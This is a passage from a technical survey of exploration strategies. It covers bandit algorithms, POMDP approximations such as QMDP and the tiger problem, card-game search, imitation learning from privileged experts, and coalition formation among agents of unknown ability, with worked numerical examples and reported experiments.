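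Rules about workload can force exploration too. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, studied a coordinator who must give each agent a fixed long-run share of the work. A hospital might, for example, require that a model read 90% of its scans and a radiologist the rest. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the coordinator sees some features of each task but does not know how accurate each agent is on tasks of that kind. It chooses the agent *a* with the highest value of

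(estimated accuracy of *a* on this task) − *η* × *Q_a*.

*Q_a* starts at zero. After every task it falls by the agent's target share, but never below zero, and it rises by 1 if the agent did the task. The number *η* sets how strictly the coordinator enforces the shares. It was 0.5 in the main experiments.

Suppose two agents should each get half the work, with estimated accuracies of 90% and 60% on every task. The first agent gets the first task, and its *Q* rises to 0.5. Its score is now 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, still above 0.60, so it also gets the second task. Its *Q* is then 1 and its score 0.40, so the third task goes to the second agent. This accounting guarantees the second agent some work however low its estimate is, and each task it does produces a result that can correct the estimate.

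Wu, Kher and Smyth ran two-agent experiments on eight datasets. Most pairs were two classifiers or two language models, and one was a person and a neural network. They compared four policies, each combining either greedy estimates or Thompson sampling (a standard exploration rule described below) with one of two statistical models. Each policy ran on 100 random orderings of the tasks, at five splits of the work. The baseline assigned tasks at random in the same proportions.

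| Prediction task | Accuracy of each agent alone | Number of tasks | Reduction in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a bank customer will subscribe to a deposit | 91% and 53% | 12,357 | 4.80–10.70 |
| Whether a tissue image shows a tumor | 69% and 69% | 2,000 | 4.25–8.03 |
| Multiple-choice questions on chemistry and foreign policy | 32% and 47% | 217 | 2.47–6.15 |
| Whether a driver will accept a coupon | 72% and 57% | 3,624 | 0.60–1.80 |

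The tumor images show how useful it is to learn what each classifier does best. The two classifiers, trained on data from different hospitals, each had an overall error rate of about 31%. Giving each classifier half the images, chosen according to its strengths, lowered the error rate to about 23%. An optimistic benchmark that learned these strengths from all the test data in advance had an error rate of 16%.

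Greedy estimates did about as well as Thompson sampling throughout. Wu and colleagues say the forced sharing of work is the likely reason, which is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate its effect. The tasks also varied, and that alone can produce exploration without a deliberate effort to explore. On the tumor images, loosening the capacity rule lowered the greedy policy's error rate, so strict enforcement evidently does not explain why greedy estimates worked there.

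Forced sharing is also an inefficient way to learn. If partner B must do 20% of the work and turns out to be weak, the coordinator loses 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 successes per task for as long as the rule lasts. If B is strong, the coordinator finds out but cannot give B more than 20%. Wu and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that respects the shares, so their regret excludes both losses. Even so, their upper bound on regret includes a term *ηT*, which grows in proportion to time unless *η* is made smaller for longer runs.

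### Users who explore for themselves

On the review site described earlier, each customer made only one choice. Most people make several, and someone with five similar documents to write might well try a second AI system on the first document. If thousands of users each explore a little for their own benefit and share the results, their combined exploration might be enough.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins show that in general it is not. In their model, users arrive one after another, and each makes *m* choices in a row between two options that either succeed or fail. Users see every earlier result, share a prior belief and plan their *m* choices optimally. They can also skip a choice, and each one they make carries a small penalty. A user may want, for example, as many successes as possible, at least one success, or no failures.

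For every fixed *m*, the better option has a positive probability of being abandoned after only a few tries. Average regret therefore grows linearly with the number of users. For *m* larger than 2, the proof assumes that the order of a user's results doesn't matter and that the cost per choice is small enough.

This happens because a user on a short visit can gather little evidence while still having choices left to use it. Suppose users initially consider every success rate for option 2 equally likely, and its first five trials all fail. Its expected success rate is then 1/7. If a user with five choices tried it four times, four successes would raise that rate to only 5/11, or about 45%. If option 1 has a steady success rate above that, no results could make option 2 the better choice while the user still has a choice left, so the user does not try it. The next user starts from the same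 record and reaches the same conclusion.

Exceptions can occur when choosing costs nothing, skipping is impossible and users need only one success. A user who succeeds on the first choice is then indifferent about the rest, and if such users choose at random, they keep both options in use and everyone learns. The proven lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, but how the true probability behaves is an open question. The result covers two options, with an extension to cases where two options look much better than all the others from the start. Within those limits, a platform has to arrange some exploration itself, even if its users already experiment.

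### Optimism

The best-known way to arrange exploration is to give little-tried options the benefit of the doubt. An *upper confidence bound* is the highest average reward that an option could plausibly have, given the data so far. The decision maker computes this bound for every option, chooses the option with the highest bound, observes the reward and recomputes. In a common version called UCB1, the bound for option *a* after *t* rounds is

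(average reward of *a*) + √(2 log *t* / *n_a*),

where *n_a* is the number of times the decision maker has tried *a*.

The coordinator in the earlier example got stuck with a 60% partner because the 90% partner failed its only trial. After 1,000 tasks, the weaker partner has an average of about 0.60 from 999 trials, and its bound is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72. The stronger partner's average is 0, but because it has had only one trial, its bound is 3.72. If the coordinator now switched to UCB1, the stronger partner would get the next task and many more, enough for its average to reflect its ability.

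An option can have a high bound because it is good, in which case choosing it is right, or because there is little data on it, in which case choosing it adds data and brings the bound closer to its true value. The logarithm keeps rising, so no option is ruled out forever.

This also explains the regret guarantee. An option that is worse than the best by Δ stops looking attractive once its bonus falls below about Δ, which takes on the order of log *T*/Δ² trials. Each of those trials loses Δ, so the option's total loss is on the order of log *T*/Δ. No algorithm that works across all such problems can do better than logarithmic growth. When the gaps may be arbitrarily small, the guarantee is roughly √*T*, because options that are hard to tell apart lose little per trial.

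### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling reaches similar guarantees by using chance. It starts from a belief about the unknown facts and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one possible version of the facts at random, according to the current belief.
2. Choose the option that would be best if that version were true.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the belief.

Each option is therefore chosen with the probability that it is the best one. In the example with partners A and B, the coordinator believes that B is strong with probability 0.4, so B gets the first task with probability 0.4. If A gets it, the coordinator's beliefs don't change, and B has the same chance at the second task. The probability that B is still untried after ten tasks is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If B proves to be weak, its chance of getting more work falls toward zero.

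Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a bound on average regret that applies to Thompson sampling with rewards between 0 and 1:

√(½ × *K* × *H* × *T*).

Here *K* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the initial belief about which option is best. Entropy is zero when the decision maker already knows the best option and is at most log *K*. For A and B it is 0.67, so the bound is about 8 successes over 100 tasks and 82 over 10,000. The plug-in rule's average regret is 12 over 100 tasks and 1,200 over 10,000.

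Russo and Van Roy also simulated ten options with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had an average regret of 28.1 and UCB1 130.7. The bonus in UCB1 is larger than it needs to be because its designers chose it to make the proof work. UCB-Tuned, a version with a smaller bonus, had a regret of 36.3.

### A test that neither rule takes

Suppose exactly one of 100 partners can do a certain job and the coordinator has no idea which. The capable partner always succeeds and the others always fail. The coordinator can use its turn either to assign a task or to run a test that earns nothing but reveals the capable partner.

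The sensible choice is to run the test first, which uses one turn and identifies the right partner for all later tasks. Thompson sampling never runs the test, because in every version of the facts it might draw, one of the partners can do the job, and giving that partner the task is better than testing. The upper confidence bound rule never runs it either, because the test is known to earn nothing, so its upper bound is zero. Both rules try the partners one by one until someone succeeds. The number of failures before that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so they waste 49.5 tasks on average.

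The example follows Russo and Van Roy, who call the test a revealing action. In their version, the test earns a small reward of 1/(2*θ*) if partner number *θ* is the capable one, and the coordinator identifies the partner from the amount. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) uses the same case to show the limits of Thompson sampling, which is well suited to problems where testing the most promising options is also the best way to learn which is best.

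These losses do not violate any regret guarantee, because they stop once the coordinator finds the capable partner, so regret does not grow with time. But regret does grow with the number of partners, and a short job may end before the coordinator finds the capable one. In a job with 50 tasks, trying partners in turn yields 12.75 successes on average, while running the test first yields 49.

Common exploration rules can also miss useful tests that don't sacrifice a turn. Russo and Van Roy describe a related problem that can be restated with 128 partners, one of whom is capable. The coordinator may give a task to a group of any size, and a group that includes the capable partner earns 1 divided by its size. A group of 64 has a one-in-two chance of earning 1/64, and a single partner has a 1-in-128 chance of earning 1. The expected reward is 1/128 either way, so the coordinator loses nothing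 on average by trying half the partners at once. Doing so also halves the list of candidates, and seven such steps are enough to find the capable partner. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds still try partners singly, because a group is never the best choice once the coordinator knows who is capable.

A shop that recommends several products at a time can make the same mistake. If it knew which type of product the customer liked, it would show only that type. Both rules therefore show one type at a time, although showing *m* types together would identify the customer's taste about *m* times as fast.

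### Looking one step ahead

An obvious fix is to calculate how much each action would improve the next decision. The *knowledge gradient* does this by scoring each action as its expected reward plus the number of rounds left times the expected improvement in the best available choice after one more observation. In the example with 100 partners, it would run the test if enough rounds remained, because a single test reveals everything.

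It fails when one observation is too weak to change the decision. Russo and Van Roy give an example with a familiar option that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds at a rate of either 75% or 25%. Suppose the decision maker gives the higher rate a probability of 0.2. One success would raise the new option's expected rate to about 46%, still below 50%, so the knowledge gradient assigns no value to trying it. Two successes in a row would raise it to about 60% and change the decision, but the rule never gets as far as the first. It uses the familiar option forever and loses 0.05 successes per task on average. (The value of perfect information, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use for exploration among partners, would be positive here.)

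In the simulation with ten options, the knowledge gradient had an average regret of 51.0. Its regret was below 0.7 in a tenth of the runs, because it found the best option almost immediately, and above 159 in another tenth. A modified version that evaluates trying the same option many times in a row lowered the average to 18.4. That version handles the familiar-option example, but it can still test candidates one at a time when testing them in groups would be far quicker.

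### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's own proposal is to compare what an action loses now with what it reveals about the best option. *Information-directed sampling* calculates two numbers for each action: the expected regret in the current round, and the information gain, which is the expected reduction in the entropy of the belief about which option is best. It then chooses actions with the probabilities that minimize

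(expected regret)² / (information gain).

For the 100 partners, with entropy measured in bits, the numbers on the first task are:

| Action | Expected regret on this task | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to one partner | 0.99 | 0.081 | 12.1 |
| Run the test | 1.00 | 6.64 | 0.15 |

The test loses only 0.01 more than a blind try and yields about 80 times as much information, so information-directed sampling runs it immediately. The rule can choose an action that has no chance of being the best one. It also counts evidence that is too weak to change the next decision, so it still tries the new option with some probability in the example where the knowledge gradient fails.

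The information has to be about which option is best, not about the world in general. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can display its whole range at no cost and let the customer pick a favorite. Displaying everything is optimal whatever the customer's tastes. Under a rule that weighted all information equally, the shop could keep hiding the customer's favorites to learn how the customer ranks the rest, and lose sales to gain information it doesn't need.

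The ratio rule sometimes randomizes, but never among more than two actions. In the example with partners A and B, it always gives B the first task. If B fails, it gives B the second task with probability 1/15, whereas the one-probe rule would return to A permanently. Any rule that depends only on the current belief needs some randomness, because without it, a rule that chose A once would choose A every time after that.

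The regret bound for information-directed sampling is at least as good as the one for Thompson sampling, and it improves when each action reveals more about the others. If every result showed how all the options would have done, the factor *K* would drop out and the bound would be √(½ × *H* × *T*). Information-directed sampling also had the lowest average regret, 18.0, in the simulation with ten options. This test was harder in one respect, because nothing in that problem is hidden from Thompson sampling.

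The rule does not account for how much time is left. With a single task remaining, it would still give that task to B, at an expected loss of 0.12, even though no later task could benefit from the result. Russo and Van Roy expect that the rule could be adapted to a known deadline but leave this for later work. In a simulation with normally distributed rewards, the knowledge gradient, which does use the deadline, had slightly lower regret than the rule over 10 rounds (9.2 against 9.8) but higher regret over 2,000 rounds (80.0 against 68.4).

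Information-directed sampling also needs more computation than Thompson sampling. In the simulations with success-or-failure rewards, it took about 0.011 seconds per decision with 10 options and 0.19 seconds with 70, because its computation grows with the square of the number of options. Thompson sampling took less than 0.00003 seconds in both cases. A fifth of a second hardly matters to a coordinator whose tasks take minutes, but it could rule the method out for a busy web service. In larger problems the information gain may be too hard to compute exactly, and Russo and Van Roy suggest estimating it from random samples of the belief. The coordinator still needs a belief detailed enough to give the probability of each result of each action, and it has to predict what a test could reveal before anyone runs it.

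## Planners and imitators that treat hidden facts as if they will be revealed

Predicting what an action might reveal is hard for one choice and much harder for a long plan. Designers therefore often have the planner assume that a fact hidden during the current decision will be visible from the next decision on. Such a planner gives actions no credit for uncovering the fact. Learners that copy a well-informed expert can end up with the same weakness, because the expert never needs to find anything out.

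### QMDP

The standard model for these problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The decision maker cannot see the state *s* of the world. Each action *a* earns a reward, may change the state and produces an observation, which may be an unreliable clue to the state. After every observation, the decision maker updates a belief *b*, where *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*. The coordinator's problem with partners A and B is a POMDP whose hidden state, B's type, never changes. An optimal plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of such plans grows so quickly that exact solutions are practical only for small problems.

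Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a much cheaper method called *QMDP*:

1. Solve the problem as if the state were always visible. The result is a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action: the total reward from taking *a* in state *s* and then acting perfectly with full sight of the state.
2. Average these numbers over the belief: *Q*(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*), where the sum runs over all states.
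3. Take the action with the highest average, update the belief and return to step 2.

Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the assumption of a fully visible state to a 1965 paper by Åström. Unlike a planner that treats the most likely state as fact, QMDP uses the whole belief, but *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) notes that neither method favors actions that gain information.

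QMDP assigns no value to information because its estimate of future reward is a straight-line function of the belief. An observation can move the belief up or down, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the old one. If B does one task, for example, the probability that B is strong becomes 0.75 after a success or about 0.08 after a failure, and the weighted average is still 0.4. A straight-line estimate therefore has the same average with or without the observation. The true value of a belief follows a curve that sags in the middle, because a decision maker who is nearly certain can choose better than one who is unsure. Moving from the middle toward the ends therefore raises the value on average, and that gain is the value of information. QMDP's straight line lies on or above this curve, so its estimates are never too low, as *Online Planning Algorithms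 for POMDPs* (Ross et al., 2008) points out.

With 100 tasks to assign, QMDP values the last 99 as if the coordinator will know B's type by then, which gives 99 × 0.72 = 71.28 expected successes no matter who does the first task. Giving the first task to A brings the total to 71.28 + 0.60 = 71.88, while giving it to B brings it to 71.76. A therefore gets the first task and, by the same comparison, all the others. The coordinator averages 60 successes, the same as with the plug-in rule, instead of the almost 72 that QMDP predicts.

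### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP comes from Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

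Suppose that each step's reward counts for 0.95 times as much as the previous step's, and add a fourth action, waiting, which costs nothing and reveals nothing. An agent that could see the tiger would open the right door at every step, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. From one step away, that future is worth 0.95 × 200 = 190. QMDP adds 190 to the immediate reward of every action:

| Action | Score if the tiger is on the left | Score if the tiger is on the right | Average at even odds |
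|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 90 | 200 | 145 |
| Open the right door | 200 | 90 | 145 |
| Listen | 189 | 189 | 189 |
| Wait | 190 | 190 | 190 |

QMDP waits, and because waiting doesn't change the belief, the scores stay the same and the agent waits forever. It earns nothing, but its estimate of future reward stays at 190.

A better plan is to listen until one side leads by two readings. The probability of being right is then 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening a door earns about 6.7 on average. Reaching a lead of two takes about 2.7 readings, so before discounting, the agent nets about 4 per door opened. With discounting, the plan is worth about 19.4 in total, compared with zero for waiting.

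In the original problem, which has no wait action, QMDP listens at first because it estimates a value of 189 for listening and 145 for opening a door. It opens a door only when the probability of being right exceeds 90%. One reading raises that probability to 85% and a lead of two raises it to 97%, so QMDP follows the better plan exactly. But it listens only because listening has the smallest penalty of any action that puts off a dangerous guess. If the agent could sit in silence for a penalty of 0.99, QMDP would choose silence. A developer who ran only the standard test would see an agent that gathers information sensibly and would miss the flaw. To expose it, the test needs an uninformative action with a slightly smaller penalty than listening.

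### Card games played as if the cards were face up

Programs for bridge and similar card games make the same assumption about hidden cards. The usual method, *perfect information Monte Carlo*, has three steps:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and play so far.
2. For each deal and each card the program could play, work out the final result if everyone played on with all the cards face up.
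3. Play the card with the best average result.

*GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) describes a bridge program that uses this method and explains why it never deliberately plays a card to gain information. Suppose the program must find a missing queen, which either opponent is equally likely to hold. Line A wins if the queen is on the left, and line B wins if it is on the right. Line C postpones the guess, and line D wins wherever the queen is. The program correctly gives A and B a 50% chance each and D 100%. But it also gives C 100%, because in every sampled deal it makes the later guess with the cards face up. It therefore picks at random between C and D, although only D is safe.

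Frank and Basin analyzed this kind of search using bridge in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996; published in a journal in 1998). They used the term *strategy fusion* for the error of planning a different continuation for each deal when a player who can't tell the deals apart must use the same one in all of them. Sampling more deals does not help, because the program solves each one on the false assumption that the player can tell them apart.

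Frank and Basin identified a second error, *non-locality*, which concerns what other players' choices reveal. Suppose an opponent who knows the deal would have taken an immediate win if one were available, but plays on. This choice shows that no such win existed. A search that looks only forward from the current position misses this information.

Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, asked why the method plays so well despite these errors. Strategy fusion leads to a bad move only if the risky line ends in a choice whose right answer differs from deal to deal and a safe alternative exists. If Ginsberg's program had no line D and the other lines were no better than a guess, it would overrate line C but lose nothing by choosing it.

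Long and colleagues then generated artificial games and let the search play against a near-perfect opponent. They varied three properties:

- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that all the options at a player's last choice lead to the same result. The search did worst when this was low, because the outcome then often depended on a late guess that it expected to get right.
- *Disambiguation* is the speed at which play reveals hidden information. As this approached its maximum, the search played much better, since its false assumption soon came true.
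- *Bias* is how strongly a game favors one side. More extreme bias helped the search somewhat.

In skat and hearts, where players reveal cards as they play them, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and almost 1, and disambiguation was about 0.6. In artificial games with similar values, the search lost only about 0.1 points per game to the near-perfect opponent, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. Long and colleagues also examined 3,000 real skat games that were still undecided with three tricks left. In these games, the search lost 0.42 tournament points per deal through its errors. Only about 15% of games are undecided that late, so the expected loss over a 180-deal tournament was 11.3 points, which is very small compared with the standard deviation of 778.

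Poker reveals much less during play. In Kuhn poker, a simplified version with three cards, leaf correlation is 0.5 and disambiguation is zero. The search still did as well as possible against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, winning an average of 0.056 bets per game as the second player, but it lost an average of 0.166 to an opponent that exploited patterns in its play. Skat and poker lie near opposite ends of the range, so we can infer little from these results about real games in between.

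Even in bridge, the errors matter in positions that call for careful planning. Ginsberg's program solved 100 of 180 training problems, while a commercial rival solved 33. Some of its failures came from not gathering information, but most came from not combining several chances of winning, which line D does. On another set of bridge problems, *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank and colleagues, 1998) found that face-up sampling solved 66%, while a method designed for hidden information solved over 95%.

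### Hindsight optimization

*Hindsight optimization* applies the same shortcut to future chance events. The planner samples many possible futures, finds the best plan for each as if it knew every event in advance, and chooses the next action with the best average result across those futures.

Suppose a player can take 5 now or bet on a coin toss, winning 10 for a correct call and losing 12 for a wrong one. The planner evaluates each sampled future with the result of the toss already given, so it always calls correctly and values the bet at 10, when the bet is really worth −1. QMDP avoids this mistake if the coin is tossed after the call, because it averages over future chance events when it solves the problem in step 1. But if the coin has already been tossed and is hidden under a cup, the result is part of the hidden state, and QMDP makes the same mistake.

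*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) compares the two methods and finds that QMDP gives the tighter upper bound on the true value, but that neither assigns value to gathering information. Both work quite well when the actions that improve the belief also earn reward directly. This is similar to how varied tasks make the greedy algorithm explore even though it doesn't plan to. Card games often meet the condition because players reveal cards by playing them.

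One fix is to delay the point at which the planner assumes everything becomes visible. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) applies this to card games and reports clear improvements, especially in games where strategy fusion is most harmful.

The tiger problem with a free wait shows how much delay a planner may need. Suppose the planner assumes that the tiger stays hidden for the current decision and the next. Waiting then scores 180.5 and listening 179.5, so it still waits. A single reading can raise the probability of being right only to 85%, which is too low to justify opening a door, so the reading has no value in its calculation. The knowledge gradient fails for the same reason. If the planner assumes that the tiger stays hidden for one more decision, there is time for two readings. Listening then scores 174.0 and waiting 171.5, so it listens. Each extra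 step of delay requires more computation, because the planner must consider more sequences of actions and observations.

### Copying an expert who can see

Robots often learn a task in two stages. First, a teacher program learns the task in a simulator, using *privileged information* such as the exact position of every object. Then a student program learns to copy the teacher using only the inputs the real robot will have, such as camera images.

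In the tiger problem, the teacher sees the tiger, opens the correct door at every step and never listens. Half the demonstrations show the left door opening and half the right, and the student can't observe anything beforehand that explains the difference. A student that matches these frequencies opens doors at random and loses an average of 45 each time, which is worse than QMDP, which waits and loses nothing. More demonstrations don't help, because the teacher never listens in those either.

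Researchers call this shortfall the *imitation gap*. According to *Racing the Clock* (2026), a paper on training robots to search for objects, Warrington and colleagues' A2D method (2021) and the ADVISOR method characterize the gap by averaging the expert's actions over what the student cannot observe. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls experts "impossibly good" when their extra information lets them outperform any policy without it.

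The gap can affect even where a robot points its camera. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a grid world in which the teacher sees all eight cells around it but the student sees only the three cells ahead. The student has to keep turning to avoid obstacles it cannot see. The teacher's fastest route never requires it to turn, so the fastest demonstrations omit the behavior the student needs most.

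*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) gives a formula for how closely a student can match its teacher. If the teacher takes different actions in situations that look the same to the student, the student can do no better than predict the most common action. In the tiger problem, this limits agreement to 50%, however large the student network is. But the paper reports that copying a privileged teacher succeeds in its own task, choosing what to measure next. The teacher's actions in that task are measurements, so its demonstrations include information gathering, although the student cannot reproduce every choice.

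### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Imitation can also lead the student to draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A student trained on many such episodes correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

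Now the model acts in the expert's place without being given the prize's location, and it picks box 1 at random. In the training data, the expert knew where the prize was and chose box 1 only when it was there. The model therefore treats its own random choice as evidence that the prize is in box 1 and assigns probability 1 to winning.

The same error would lower the coordinator's success rate with partners A and B. Suppose a model learns from the records of a manager who knew B's type and gave B all the work if B was strong and none otherwise. The model gives B the first task with probability 0.4 and then infers from its own choice that B is strong. It keeps using B even after a failure, which it treats as bad luck because even a strong partner fails one task in ten. If the model starts with A, it infers that B is weak and keeps using A. Its expected success rate is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.60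 = 55.2%, below the plug-in rule's 60%.

The remedy is to learn from the results of one's own actions but not from the fact of having chosen them. If *θ* is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result, the faulty update multiplies three terms:

P(*θ*) × P(*a* | *θ*) × P(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

The middle term is the probability that an informed expert would have chosen *a*. For the model's own actions, Ortega and colleagues remove that term and rescale the rest so that the probabilities add to 1. A failure by B then counts against B, as it should. They show that a model that updates this way and otherwise follows the expert's predicted choices is using Thompson sampling. Keeping the term for the model's own actions does little harm when observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden fact anyway.

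### Changing the teacher or the training signal

Some fixes make the teacher behave in ways the student can copy. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* and *RAIL* (2026) both train teachers to account for the student's limits. In the grid world, such a teacher turns to look where it is going, even though it doesn't need to. *Racing the Clock* instead varies the information the teacher is given. It compares a planner that is given the target object's location with one that isn't and must search room by room. The second planner's demonstrations include searching, but it has to solve a harder problem.

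Another option is to use privileged information only for judging the student's actions. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains a student to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The part of the program that estimates what to expect can see the true state. Unlike QMDP, which assumes that later decisions will be made with the state in view, it estimates the results of a policy that will still be unable to see the state. Listening for the tiger can therefore earn credit, because it leads to better choices of door later.

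This approach needs data that already includes the informative actions. Walsman and colleagues' method, ELF Distillation, also uses rewards from the environment to guide learning when imitation alone is not enough. It outperformed several strong alternatives in grid worlds and a 3D video-game environment.

### Imitating the expert after the student's own mistakes

A method called ASTEROID gets exploration out of an expert that never explores. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, explain it with three doors, one of which is correct and stays correct over several attempts. Training proceeds in rounds:

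1. The student copies the expert's demonstrations and learns to pick a door at random.
2. The student makes one attempt in each of many training tasks. The program pairs the record of that attempt with the expert's action in the same task. After a success, the expert goes to the same door, and after a failure, to one of the other two. The student learns to do likewise.
3. The student makes two attempts before the expert acts. If both failed, the expert always goes to the third door, and the student learns that too.

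The trained student finds the correct door after two attempts on average and then stays with it. A plain imitator averages three attempts and keeps guessing even after a success. The student's behavior approximates Thompson sampling, although the program never calculates a belief.

The student has to generate the training records itself, because in use it will face the consequences of its own choices. If the average training error is *ε*, the bound on the total departure from Thompson sampling grows like *εK* over *K* attempts. For a student trained on a fixed set of records, the departure can grow like *εK²*, which over 20 attempts is 400*ε* rather than 20*ε*, ignoring constants. A standard method that also uses the student's own experience, but has the expert correct each step separately, did worse than plain imitation. It teaches the average of the expert's possible actions, so the student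 wavers between them.

Poddar and colleagues report that, across 11 environments, ASTEROID earned about twice the reward of the alternatives for the same amount of exploration. Training took up to 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. They also tested a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube with its cameras off, using only the positions of its joints and gripper. ASTEROID increased success by 40% over plain imitation, but this figure is imprecise because there were only ten trials.

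In another test, a simulated robot had to use a camera on its wrist to find a peg, then insert the peg into a hole. ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time, and the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled the robot by writing short programs, about 50%. Poddar and colleagues conclude that frontier models cannot explore in this way. The evidence for that is weaker than the 28-point difference suggests, because much of the difference was there before either had to search. With everything visible, Claude succeeded about 65% of the time and ASTEROID's expert about 90%. Claude's success rate fell by about 15 points when the scene was hidden, while ASTEROID finished about 12 points below its expert.

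ASTEROID can search only by trying actions the expert would take in some version of the task. This is enough for the three doors, where opening a wrong door rules it out. In the tiger problem, the expert never listens, so the student never learns to listen. It can find out where the tiger is only by opening a door, after which the tiger moves to a random side. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training an additional policy to gather the information the expert's actions cannot reveal.

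## Forming and coordinating teams whose abilities are unknown

So far, one decision maker has chosen every action. When agents choose for themselves, an agent can test a partner only if the partner agrees to work with it. One agent's mistake can also stop others from learning or keep them from their best partners.

### Choosing partners repeatedly

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier study agents that form new teams, or *coalitions*, in every round. Each agent has a fixed *type*, which describes its abilities. It knows its own type and holds a belief about everyone else's. A round has three steps:

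1. The agents negotiate over who will work together, what each coalition will do and how its members will share the reward.
2. Each coalition carries out its action. The probability of each outcome depends on the action and on the members' types.
3. Each agent sees the outcome of its own coalition's work and updates its belief before the next negotiation.

Let *t* be one possible combination of types for the coalition's members. After action *α* and outcome *o*, the new probability of *t* is proportional to

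P(*o* | *α*, *t*) × (old probability of *t*).

The agent's belief has to cover combinations of types because, after a shared result, learning about one member changes what the agent should believe about the others. Suppose an agent works with two partners, each of whom is independently skilled with probability 0.5. The job succeeds 90% of the time if both are skilled, 50% if one is and 10% if neither is. After a success, each partner is skilled with probability 0.70. If the agent later discovers that the first partner is unskilled, the probability that the second is skilled rises to 0.83, even if the agent hasn't worked with the second partner again, because the job would probably have failed if neither had been skilled.

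An ideal agent would value each possible agreement by its immediate reward plus the future value of what the agent would learn from it. This is impractical for two reasons. First, there are too many combinations of partners' types to consider. Nine partners with ten possible types each give a billion. Second, an agreement needs the others' consent, so the agent has to predict which agreements they will accept without seeing most of the results that shape their beliefs.

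### How much is it worth to find out?

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore compare several simpler rules, which differ in how they value an agreement:

- The *myopic* rule uses the agent's expected share of the immediate reward, averaged over its belief. This is a plug-in rule.
- The *most-likely-type* rule treats each partner's most probable type as fact and works out the immediate reward from that.
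- *One-step lookahead* adds the value of the next round, given what the agent would believe after each possible outcome. It values that next round myopically, and it has to predict how the next negotiation will go.
- *Value of perfect information*, or VPI, starts from the myopic value and adds the expected gain from learning the true types of the coalition's members.

A fifth rule combines the last two by adding the value of perfect information to the lookahead values.

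To calculate the gain for VPI, let *q*₁ be the expected value of the agent's favorite agreement and *q*₂ that of its second choice. Let *q*\* be the value that some agreement would prove to have if its members' types became known. The gain from learning *q*\* is

- *q*\* − *q*₁, if the agreement is not the favorite and *q*\* is above *q*₁;
- *q*₂ − *q*\*, if the agreement is the favorite and *q*\* is below *q*₂;
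- zero otherwise.

The agent averages this gain over its belief, adds the average to the agreement's expected value and negotiates using the totals. The first line covers the discovery that partner B is strong, and the second covers the discovery that a favorite is worse than expected. Suppose the favorite team is equally likely to be worth 90 or 30, and the second choice is worth 50. Half the time, the agent would learn that the favorite is worth only 30 and gain 20 by switching. The expected gain is therefore 10, which raises the favorite's total from its expected value of 60 to 70.

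The rule is only an approximation, as partners A and B show. B's expected success rate of 0.48 and the expected gain of 0.12 from learning B's type add up to A's rate of 0.60, so VPI ranks the two equally. If B had a 0.3 probability of being strong, B's total would be 0.50 and B would never get a task, even though one probe of B would add about 2.3 successes on average over 100 tasks. VPI overstates what a single task reveals by assuming that the task fully reveals B's type. It also counts the gain only once, although the knowledge would be useful in every later task. These errors have opposite effects, and how well they offset each other depends on the problem.

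### Software companies and train robbers

In the first experiment, ten agents repeatedly formed companies to bid for software projects. Everyone knew whether each agent was an interface designer, a programmer or a systems engineer, but not how good it was. Designers and engineers had three possible quality levels and programmers had four. Bids for large projects rarely paid off unless the company had high total quality and a good mix of roles.

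Each rule ran 30 times for 500 rounds, with all ten agents using the same rule. A reward counted for 1.5% less with each round, so the first 100 rounds carried 78% of the total weight, and a rule that learned slowly could not make up the lost reward later.

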